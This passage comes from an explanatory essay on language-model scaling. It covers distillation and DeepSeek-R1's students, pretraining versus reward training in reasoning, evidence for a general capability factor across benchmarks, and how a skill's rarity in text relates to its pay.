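As the teacher improves, its loss L_T falls but M can rise, so a better teacher eventually produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that students matched the probabilities of stronger teachers less closely, presumably because a strong teacher makes distinctions that a weak student can't learn. The formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for its teacher, but some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

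Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training when the student had a modest amount of text or compute, but ordinary training caught up when there was enough of either. Ordinary training also gave a better result when the compute budget had to cover training a teacher for a single student. Even an existing teacher takes a lot of compute to run. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token and prediction takes roughly 2, so an 8-billion-parameter teacher's predictions take more than twice as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter student on the same text.

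These results concern average loss on the kind of web text the teacher learned from. They don't cover the usual commercial case, in which a developer also curates the data by choosing what the teacher writes about.

Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with 3.8 billion parameters would stay about 0.22 nats above the floor even with unlimited training text, while Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, came within about 0.16 nats of it. Yet Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 69% on MMLU in 2024, slightly more than Chinchilla's 67.5%. If the fit applies to phi-3-mini, the smaller model matched Chinchilla on the test despite being worse at predicting ordinary text.

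Other evidence also suggests that average loss is a poor way to compare models with different training data. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) could predict a model's average error on 17 tasks from its loss, but only among models trained on the same data.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the clearest demonstration of distilled reasoning in January 2025. Its R1 model has 671 billion parameters and had learned to work through problems at length, largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them problems with worked solutions written by R1, and trained six smaller open models on the text. These are some of the scores it reported:

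| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Advanced science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| o1-mini | Undisclosed | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

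The smallest student solved three times as many of the mathematics problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions, which require more knowledge. The mathematics comparison favors the students because GPT-4o answered without a long chain of thought. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained heavily on mathematics.

Even so, a model with 32 billion parameters came close to its 671-billion-parameter teacher, R1, so most of these problems didn't require a network of R1's size. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It solved 47% of the mathematics problems, considerably fewer than the model that learned from the teacher's solutions.

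It is harder to tell whether these skills had first appeared at larger scale because they were rare. People usually publish finished proofs without their false starts, so R1's solutions made long worked reasoning far more common in the training data. But the solutions also made the problems easier by dividing them into small steps. The students' results show that a small network can carry out those steps one at a time, but they don't show that it could have found the answer in one go.

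The 800,000 examples are also very few compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so the students probably already had many of the component skills. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, takes a similar view of more recent models in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He describes distillation as a way to start reasoning behaviour, with a great deal of other training still to do, and thinks it is contributing less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

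Lambert reports that leading open projects have had trouble improving their results by switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. This resembles the capacity gap, but it could also be that some teachers' styles are easier for a student to learn from.

### More capability per parameter

Better data and distillation are part of a wider trend towards smaller models that match older, larger ones. To measure it, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

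density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / the model's actual parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would. The researchers trained reference models of only six sizes, up to about 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve from size to loss on the test answers and another from loss to score, then used both curves in reverse to convert any score into a number of parameters.

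Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release. A later version of the study, published in November 2025, covered 51 models. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives the doubling time in that version as 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh in a year.

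The densing law can't show how much of this came from better data. The researchers calculated density as if the reference model had trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 10 trillion has a higher density because of the extra text as well as better methods. Tsinghua University attributes the trend to advances in model design, training methods and data processing together. The trend also depends on the researchers' choice of five tests, which cover academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

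Distillation alone doesn't seem to explain the trend. When Xiao and colleagues compared models with distilled or pruned versions of them, the smaller versions usually had lower densities, meaning that their scores had fallen by more than the reduction in size would account for.

The densing law doesn't seem to hold for obscure facts. Scores on Li's test barely rose over time among models of the same size, whereas the law would imply a gain of about 1.3 percentage points a month.

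### Style, facts and familiar tests

An influential early study by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues in 2023 suggested that student models mostly copy their teachers' style. They trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. The students learned to sound confident and well organised, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of knowledge and ability showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered closely.

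The R1 students show that this result was not a general limit on distillation. A competition problem has one right answer, so a model can't score well by sounding confident. The R1 students also learned from better material, with full worked solutions, and started from stronger models. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, model-written data became useful for training after pretraining only once teachers were as good as GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was too unreliable. But the R1 students did best on the kinds of problem their examples covered, so the exception Gudibande and colleagues found still matters.

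Students may also copy their teachers' mistakes. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Independently trained models almost never did, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 agreed with each of several models from other companies 36% to 50% of the time. Li suggests that Baidu may have trained it on a mixture of their outputs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of shared errors is often small.

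Factual knowledge remains the clearest weakness of small models. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini in 2024 as a cheaper and more capable replacement for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it scored 55.4% on Li's test, compared with 62.2% for the older model. Li thinks the lower score may be because GPT-4o mini is smaller, though OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

The same secrecy makes it hard to learn much from claims that a developer's cheaper model is now nearly as good as its flagship. Li found that the cheaper "Flash" versions of closed models usually had almost as much obscure factual knowledge as the "Pro" versions. This would be evidence against a strict link between size and factual knowledge if the Flash versions are much smaller, but they may not be. A developer can also charge less because a model uses fewer of its parameters for each token or runs on more efficient software, or because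 the developer accepts a lower profit.

Familiar tests can make small models look better than they are. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several model families, including phi, seemed to have fitted the original test too closely. Overfitting doesn't explain all of phi's success, because phi-4 beat GPT-4o on American mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected the model's training data.

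A model can also do well on a new test only because the test is narrow. Researchers at Amazon Web Services trained a model with 350 million parameters to call software tools, and it passed 77.55% of the tasks on a test of that skill, while ChatGPT, using chain of thought, passed 26%. Specialisation made the small model more useful for this job, but it probably couldn't replace ChatGPT at others.

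A teacher can't demonstrate a skill that it lacks. Somebody had to train R1 before smaller models could learn from it, and a new skill may first appear in a large model even if a small one can learn it later. Examples of proving new theorems or finding unknown security flaws are rare in any collection of text. Developers can pay experts to write more, or have models attempt many problems and keep the solutions that pass a check. Having models attempt problems works only if a model already succeeds occasionally and someone can recognise a correct solution.

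## Does reasoning come from predicting text or from later training by reward?

Reasoning comes from both. Predicting text teaches a model most of the component skills, and reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, trains the model to use them far more reliably. In controlled experiments, rewards have also taught models to combine skills in ways they could hardly manage before, but only when the models already had those skills.

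The explanations based on rarity and depth both concern pretraining and use the falling loss to identify skills that models learn late. If models learn some reasoning skills only after pretraining, the loss curve may not show them at all.

### A fixed number of layers

To predict each token, a language model passes information through a stack of layers, using each layer once. A model with 100 layers can do many computations in parallel within each layer, but in a single prediction it can't do thousands of steps in a row if each step needs the result of the one before.

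Many long tasks can be done in fewer steps by working in parallel. A network could add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. But nobody knows a general shortcut for working out what an arbitrary computer program will do after 10,000 steps. If a web page shows such a program and then its output, the model has to predict the output without running the program. More training text won't fix this. More layers would help, but if developers make a network deeper and wider in proportion, ten times as many parameters gives it only about 2.2 times as many layers.

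A model can get around the limit by writing a chain of thought. It writes an intermediate result, reads it back as input and starts again at the first layer. Liu and colleagues, who tested whether models can combine skills from examples, cite theoretical work showing that this lets a model do more calculations in series, as if it had more layers. A chain of 10,000 tokens gives a 100-layer model up to a million layers in series. The model has to write down whatever the next step needs, because a result from the top layer can return to the first layer only through the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token carries at most about 16 bits.

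Pretraining can teach a model to write out chains of reasoning, since some authors show their working. But most authors leave steps out, and the model can't write the missing steps before it has to predict the next word. The loss therefore measures what a model can work out without writing those steps, which may be much less than it could work out with them.

### How a smooth curve can hide missing skills

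Michaud has pointed out that a network can be unable to learn some skills without a kink appearing in its scaling curve. Suppose it can never learn one in every M skills, or quanta, however large it is, perhaps because those skills take too many steps. Under the quantization model, its loss still falls with the same exponent but levels off at a higher value.

To see why, number the quanta from most to least used, and let the network miss numbers M, 2M, 3M and so on. Each of these is M^(α+1) times rarer than the corresponding quantum in the full list 1, 2, 3…, and the full list covers all the tokens. The missing quanta therefore account for a share M^−(α+1) of the tokens. Beyond position n, which is as far as the network has got, it can still learn all but one quantum in M. Its loss is then approximately

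L(n) = E + s × M^−(α+1) + (1 − 1/M) × K·n^−α

where s is again the loss saved each time a quantum helps. The middle term never changes, so it looks like part of the floor. The last term is the old power law, slightly reduced.

With M = 10 and α = 0.34, this changes the earlier worked example as follows:

| Position reached in the list | Tokens that depend on a missing skill, if the network can learn every skill | The same, if it can never learn every tenth skill |
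|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.93% | 11.71% |
| 2,675 | 5.67% | 9.68% |
| 7,157 | 4.06% | 8.23% |
| 19,145 | 2.91% | 7.19% |
| No limit | 0% | 4.57% |

A scaling law fitted to the right-hand column would have the usual exponent and a slightly higher floor, so a researcher would mistake the extra loss for irreducible loss. If each use of a skill lowers the loss by 1 nat, the floor rises by 0.046 nats, about a third of the difference between the two published estimates of Chinchilla's floor.

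The gap could easily be smaller. A network that learned the first 1,000 skills and missed every tenth one after that would fall short on only 0.8% of tokens. This calculation assumes that the missing skills are spread evenly through the list. If they became steadily more common further down, the exponent could also change. The calculation means that a smooth curve is no evidence that a network has learned all the reasoning skills, but it gives no reason to think that any are missing.

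### Many attempts at the same problem

In the usual form of reward training, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If every attempt fails, training has no success to reinforce, which suggests that rewards might only make a model do more often what it could already do occasionally.

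Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
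|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 42% | 50% |
| pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Training has made this model much better on a single attempt, but it has also lost its small chance of solving the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models solved more problems than the base models they were trained from when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In another run, reward training raised the share of training problems solved with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%,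 but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the working behind the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In programming, a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests. In a check of only two competition problems, a base model also gave its trained version's solutions about as much probability as its own more likely solutions.

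Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training doesn't give models fundamentally new reasoning, and left open whether much more of it would. But by their measure, a model can have a skill even if it rarely succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use unless someone can pick out the right answer, so raising its success rate from 1% to 90% is a large gain even if nothing about the solution is new. The web also contains a lot of mathematics and programming, so the base models may have had little left to learn about the problems in these tests.

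### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided the second problem by inventing their own skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model further in different ways, testing it on combinations of functions that they had left out of this second stage:

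| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Predicting correct solutions to pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In the first row, the model had been rewarded on single functions and got about 90% of them right. If solving a pair required only getting both functions right, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs. It solved less than a third as many, so combining functions was a separate skill, which the model learned when rewarded for solving pairs. After that training, its accuracy on combinations of four functions also rose from 1% to 15%.

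The second row shows that examples of pairs weren't enough. The model trained by prediction practised on the same problems but learned only from its own correct solutions. Reward training also makes wrong attempts less probable, which may be partly why it worked so much better.

Training by reward also raised pass@k on combinations that the model had almost never solved before, even in many attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that tests mixing easy and hard problems hide such gains, because training does not push a model to learn a new skill for problems it can already solve.

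Depth also affects the order in which models learn from rewards. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) splits the work into two equal parts, while 9 − (5 − (3 − 2)) nests one step inside another. Models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones. They had lasting trouble when the nested part came on the right, perhaps because a model writing from left to right has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

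### Varying pretraining and rewards separately

Nobody knows exactly which skills an ordinary language model's pretraining covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained networks with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the networks by reward on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

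On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved first attempts but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when reward training used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the network could already solve occasionally. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which it could almost never solve before. Training directly on problems of 17 to 20 operations didn't produce the same gains, presumably because the network had too few successes to learn from.

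In a second experiment, they kept the reward training fixed and varied the pretraining text. The networks saw problems of up to 20 operations set in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems set in another. When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, reward training did not teach the networks to solve longer problems set in it. At 1%, the networks improved greatly, even on 20-operation problems.

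These results explain much of the disagreement between the two sides, since Yue and colleagues tested familiar kinds of problem and Yuan and colleagues tested new ones. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of practice, and 10 million weren't enough. A skill that appears so often is far more common than the rare ones that, according to the quantization model, large networks add last. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger network would need less practice.

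### How much must a model already know?

Researchers still disagree about whether knowing separate skills is enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded models for solving two kinds of mathematical problem separately. The models often scored over 69% on each kind but mostly failed when a problem needed both skills. Yuan and colleagues would expect this, because nothing in the training encouraged the models to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on single skills didn't reliably teach models to combine them, although training on combined tasks did improve the single skills.

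Rewarding models for solving combined problems seems to help them with longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Compared with training on single problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion one. These are average scores, so some of the gain could come from better reliability rather than a new skill.

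Two other results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the string experiment. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewards extended a model's ability to chain calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if it had first trained on worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, rewards brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Ma and Anand (2026) likewise found in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that models learned to combine steps from worked examples, and that rewards did not lead to deeper combinations. A handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not help.

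One possible explanation is that the Llama model in the string experiment had already been trained on a lot of computer code, which is full of functions inside other functions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and Anand also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on tasks that involved writing programs.

Longer reward training might also matter. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged training uncovered strategies that base models couldn't find even with extensive sampling. Zhang and colleagues say the method succeeded on artificial reasoning tasks where the base models were weak, which fits their own results. But models reach plateaus in this kind of training, and NVIDIA, which developed the method, has since introduced a follow-up to address them.

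### What this does to the last part of the loss

Gwern's argument that "the last bits are deepest" implies that larger models will learn deeper reasoning as their loss falls, but this is probably wrong for some reasoning. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than a network has layers, the loss can level off without the network learning to do it in one pass, though the network might still do it by writing out the steps. The string experiment also shows that a model can learn to combine skills through training that isn't aimed at lowering its loss on ordinary text.

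A weaker version of the argument still holds, because rewards can't teach a model anything from problems it never solves. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up, it will succeed at least once on about one occasion in 1,250. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 100, that rises to about one occasion in 13, which gives reward training far more successes to learn from. A small fall in loss could therefore matter a great deal for reasoning, even if the pretrained model still failed 99% of the time.

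But pretraining need not add a hard skill in such a case. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, the models had lacked practice with two-operation problems in an unfamiliar setting, which is closer to a rare skill than a hard one. To find out which kind of skill matters in large models, researchers could give the same reward training to models that differ only in pretraining loss. They could then examine what the lower-loss models could already do, before the reward training, on the problems that only those models learned to solve.

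## Do later gains spread across tasks, as general intelligence would?

Later gains do spread across tasks to some extent. Newer and larger models usually beat older ones on many different kinds of tests, so a single number for each model accounts for most of the differences in their scores. But a long list of unrelated niche skills would produce the same pattern if every model learned them in roughly the same order. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others are more informative. Training on extra mathematical text has helped little outside mathematics, while rewarding models for solving mathematical problems has helped more.

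If the last reductions in a model's loss come from learning the deepest reasoning, that learning should raise its scores in chemistry, law and chess together, because all three need reasoning. If they come instead from learning rarely used skills, each skill should help only with its own narrow kind of question. A larger model would then still improve in all three subjects, but only by learning separate skills for each, and teaching it more chess would not improve its law scores.

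### One number for many tests

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence, g, explains this. Researchers often measure such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 pretrained models. One dimension, roughly an average of all eight tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three dimensions explained about 97%. Within each model family, scores on the main dimension rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

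Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation in models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. But the tests were less varied than those psychologists use, since nine of the 12 drew their questions from MMLU. An earlier study of 29 models and 27 tasks by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one.

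Three analyses from 2026 also found one dominant dimension: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*. Their methods differ slightly, so the percentages are only roughly comparable:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
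| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several reasoning settings) | 12 | 79% |

Some of this agreement between tests exists because the samples mix old and new models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the share of the variation common to the tests fell from 75% to 60%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true fall could be zero.

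Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in that study lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Test scores are still fairly correlated after the adjustment, but much of the general factor reflects larger and newer models doing better at most things.

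There are also signs of smaller dimensions. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main dimension captured only about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models that were good at operating computers but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

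Krakauer reports that the general factor weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, with its share falling to 64% on four tests. That figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

### How niche skills can mimic general ability

Suppose there are 12 skills, numbered from the most to the least used in ordinary text, and none of them helps with any other. A chemistry test needs skills 1, 4, 7 and 10, a law test needs 2, 5, 8 and 11, and a chess test needs 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each skill earns a quarter of the marks on its test. Four invented models learn the skills in order and stop at different points:

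| Model | Skills learned | Chemistry | Law | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 1 to 5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 1 to 8 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| D | 1 to 10 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

These scores rise together only because the number of skills a model has learned determines its score on every test. Principal component analysis therefore attributes about 94% of the variation to one general dimension, even though the models have no general ability.

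Real models do seem to learn simple skills in similar orders, as the quantization model predicts for models trained on similar text. One would therefore expect a strong general factor whether late skills are rare and unrelated or depend on one deep ability. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Krakauer cites Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

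Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, developers can raise only one underlying ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Epoch AI thinks the Claude dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

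Telling these possibilities apart requires changing one ability and measuring the others. If a tutor taught model A skills 6, 9 and 12, its chess score would rise to 100% and its other scores would stay at 25%. If the models had a general ability and chess lessons improved it, the other scores would rise too.

### Does mathematics help with other subjects?

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the real experiment closest to pretraining in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*. They took two models that other developers had trained further on mathematical text, gave them and the models they started from the same training in conversation, and then compared each with its starting model.

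The extra text raised scores on two mathematics tests by 16 to 24 percentage points. On eight tests of other reasoning, one model improved on six, and its average score across all eight rose by about 2 points. The other model improved on four, and its average fell by about 1 point. The first had started as a programming model, so it may have benefited from almost any extra text.

Rewards seem to spread further. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions:

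| Test | Before | After rewards | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Health care questions | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

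Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the rewarded copy improved on every other test in the table. Planning accounts for about two thirds of its total gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The original model's planning score was so low that it may have had trouble giving answers in the required form, and either kind of training could have fixed that. The gains in science and programming are better evidence that something learned from mathematics helped with other tasks.

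A habit of working through problems at length may have spread across tasks. Zhou and colleagues examined a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 817 mathematical problems with long solutions. Its score on advanced science questions rose by about 10% of its original value, and it also wrote much longer answers in other subjects. So few examples probably couldn't teach it much new reasoning, but they could have taught it to use what it already knew more carefully. This improvement is general, but it came from training after pretraining, so it doesn't show that a falling pretraining loss brings similar benefits.

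Some skills may be neither niche nor fully general. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) studied which worked examples help a model with a new problem. For a geometry problem that uses the pigeonhole principle (if there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least one pigeonhole gets at least two letters), they compared training on number theory problems that use the same principle with training on geometry problems that use a different method.

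Examples that used the same method helped more than examples on the same topic in all 40 comparisons, across five models. The pigeonhole principle is useful in several branches of mathematics, but it won't help a model answer questions about medicine. Larger models could improve across many subjects by learning many such methods, without having a single ability that improves everything.

### Puzzles unlike the training text

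Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that wasn't in the models' training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt at such a test. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%.

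Those scores are evidence against a very broad general ability, since models that did well on difficult science and programming tests could do almost nothing with unfamiliar games. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may be good at learning in new situations, or its developers may have trained it on similar games once the format was known. Developers also change many things besides pretraining between models, so a higher score wouldn't show how much a lower loss had contributed.

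A score can also depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. If the harness doesn't help the model keep track of a long game, the model may fail even though it could have worked out the rules.

### Similar brains, different abilities

Differences between people are another reason to think that small differences could have broad effects. In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren Millidge points out that human brains vary in size by less than a factor of two, yet people differ greatly in ability, and those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If brains followed a scaling law like that of language models, size could explain only small differences in ability. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, for example, doubling the number of parameters removes only about 21% of the loss caused by a model's limited size.

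Millidge considers four explanations:

- People may be at a point where a tiny reduction in prediction error makes many more tasks solvable.
- Human differences may really be small, and only look large because intelligence tests leave out tasks that everyone or no one can do.
- The differences may come from something other than size, such as harmful mutations that make signals in the brain noisier.
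- Some brains may be wired in a way that makes better use of the same size and experience.

He favours a combination of the first and third, with a small contribution from the second. The size of human differences is hard to judge because ability has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

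Only Millidge's first explanation implies that the last reductions in loss are unusually valuable, and it doesn't require them to come from deep reasoning. Under the quantization model, for example, a network close to the lowest possible loss could become able to do many more tasks just by learning rare, unrelated skills.

If the noise explanation is right, people have a real general ability, because more reliable signals would help with any task that takes many steps. But the comparison with scaling laws would be less useful, because two people with brains of the same size could differ greatly in reliability, just as two language models of the same size can differ greatly in reasoning because of their training.

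## Are skills that are rare in text the ones that earn money?

Some rare skills earn money, but a skill's rarity in text is a poor guide to how much it earns. Programming pays well although the web is full of code, and hardly anyone would pay for a fact as rare as the name of a third-division goalkeeper from 1957. Nobody seems to have measured whether rarer skills in training text are more or less valuable on average. If larger models mainly add rarer skills, as in the quantization model, this relationship determines whether each tenfold increase in compute adds more or less value than the one before.

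### Three kinds of rarity

A skill can be rare because people seldom write about it, because few workers have it, or because people seldom need it. How often people write about a skill affects when a language model learns it. Pay depends more on how many workers have the skill and how much customers want it.

Skills that are rare in text are often not the ones that earn money. The amount written about a skill also may not match how many people have it or how often they use it. Few people can take out an appendix, but hospitals need someone to do it every day, and medical textbooks explain it at length. Airline pilots almost never have to land on water, but they all learn how to, and newspapers and accident reports have described such landings many times. Perhaps only two carers know how to calm a particular nursing-home resident who wakes up frightened. They do it most nights, but neither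 has ever written it down.

Comparing rarity in text with pay gives four combinations:

| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Common in text | Cooking ordinary meals | Programming |
| Rare in text | Obscure trivia, calming a particular resident | Unwritten craft knowledge, such as how to adjust a temperamental machine in a chip factory |

The two carers at the nursing home earn little even though what they know is unwritten, scarce and used every day. A new carer could learn it in a few weeks, so the home doesn't have to pay much to keep them. A chip factory can't replace an experienced engineer so easily.

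### Why some expertise pays

In a 2024 essay, the economist David Autor compared air traffic controllers with school crossing guards. Both make quick decisions that prevent fatal collisions, but American controllers earn about four times as much. Controllers need years of training, while most adults could start work as a crossing guard almost immediately. Expertise pays well when customers need it and few people have it. The amount of text about a skill affects its pay only if people can learn the skill by reading alone.

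Autor and Neil Thompson applied this idea to automation in *Expertise* (2025). They argue that automating the easy part of a job raises pay, because the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. By the same argument, automating the hard part lets more people do the job, and pay falls. They found both patterns in four decades of American data. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost more of the expert work, and their pay fell as their numbers grew.

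Anthropic expects language models to have similarly mixed effects. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, which covers the company's January 2026 study of how people use Claude, gives two examples. Travel agents would lose trip planning and keep mainly ticketing and payments, which take less skill. Property managers would lose accounting and keep contract negotiations, which take more skill.

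The amount a skill earns can change once a machine learns it. If every leading model could draft a sound contract, the price of a draft would fall towards the cost of running a model, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Today's wages are a rough guide to what customers would save by using the first model to learn a skill, but a poor guide to what developers will earn from that skill once their competitors' models have learned it too.

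Anthropic's own hiring may be an early sign of this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment, and put relatively less weight on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan. Junior technical positions have also become a smaller share of the company's hiring. Programming is one of the most common skills in training text, so it makes sense that pay for it would change early. But this is a single company studying itself, it sells AI, and few other employers use AI as heavily.

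### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can't teach a beginner to balance by explanation alone. Social scientists call this tacit knowledge, and it matters in technical work too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published instructions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

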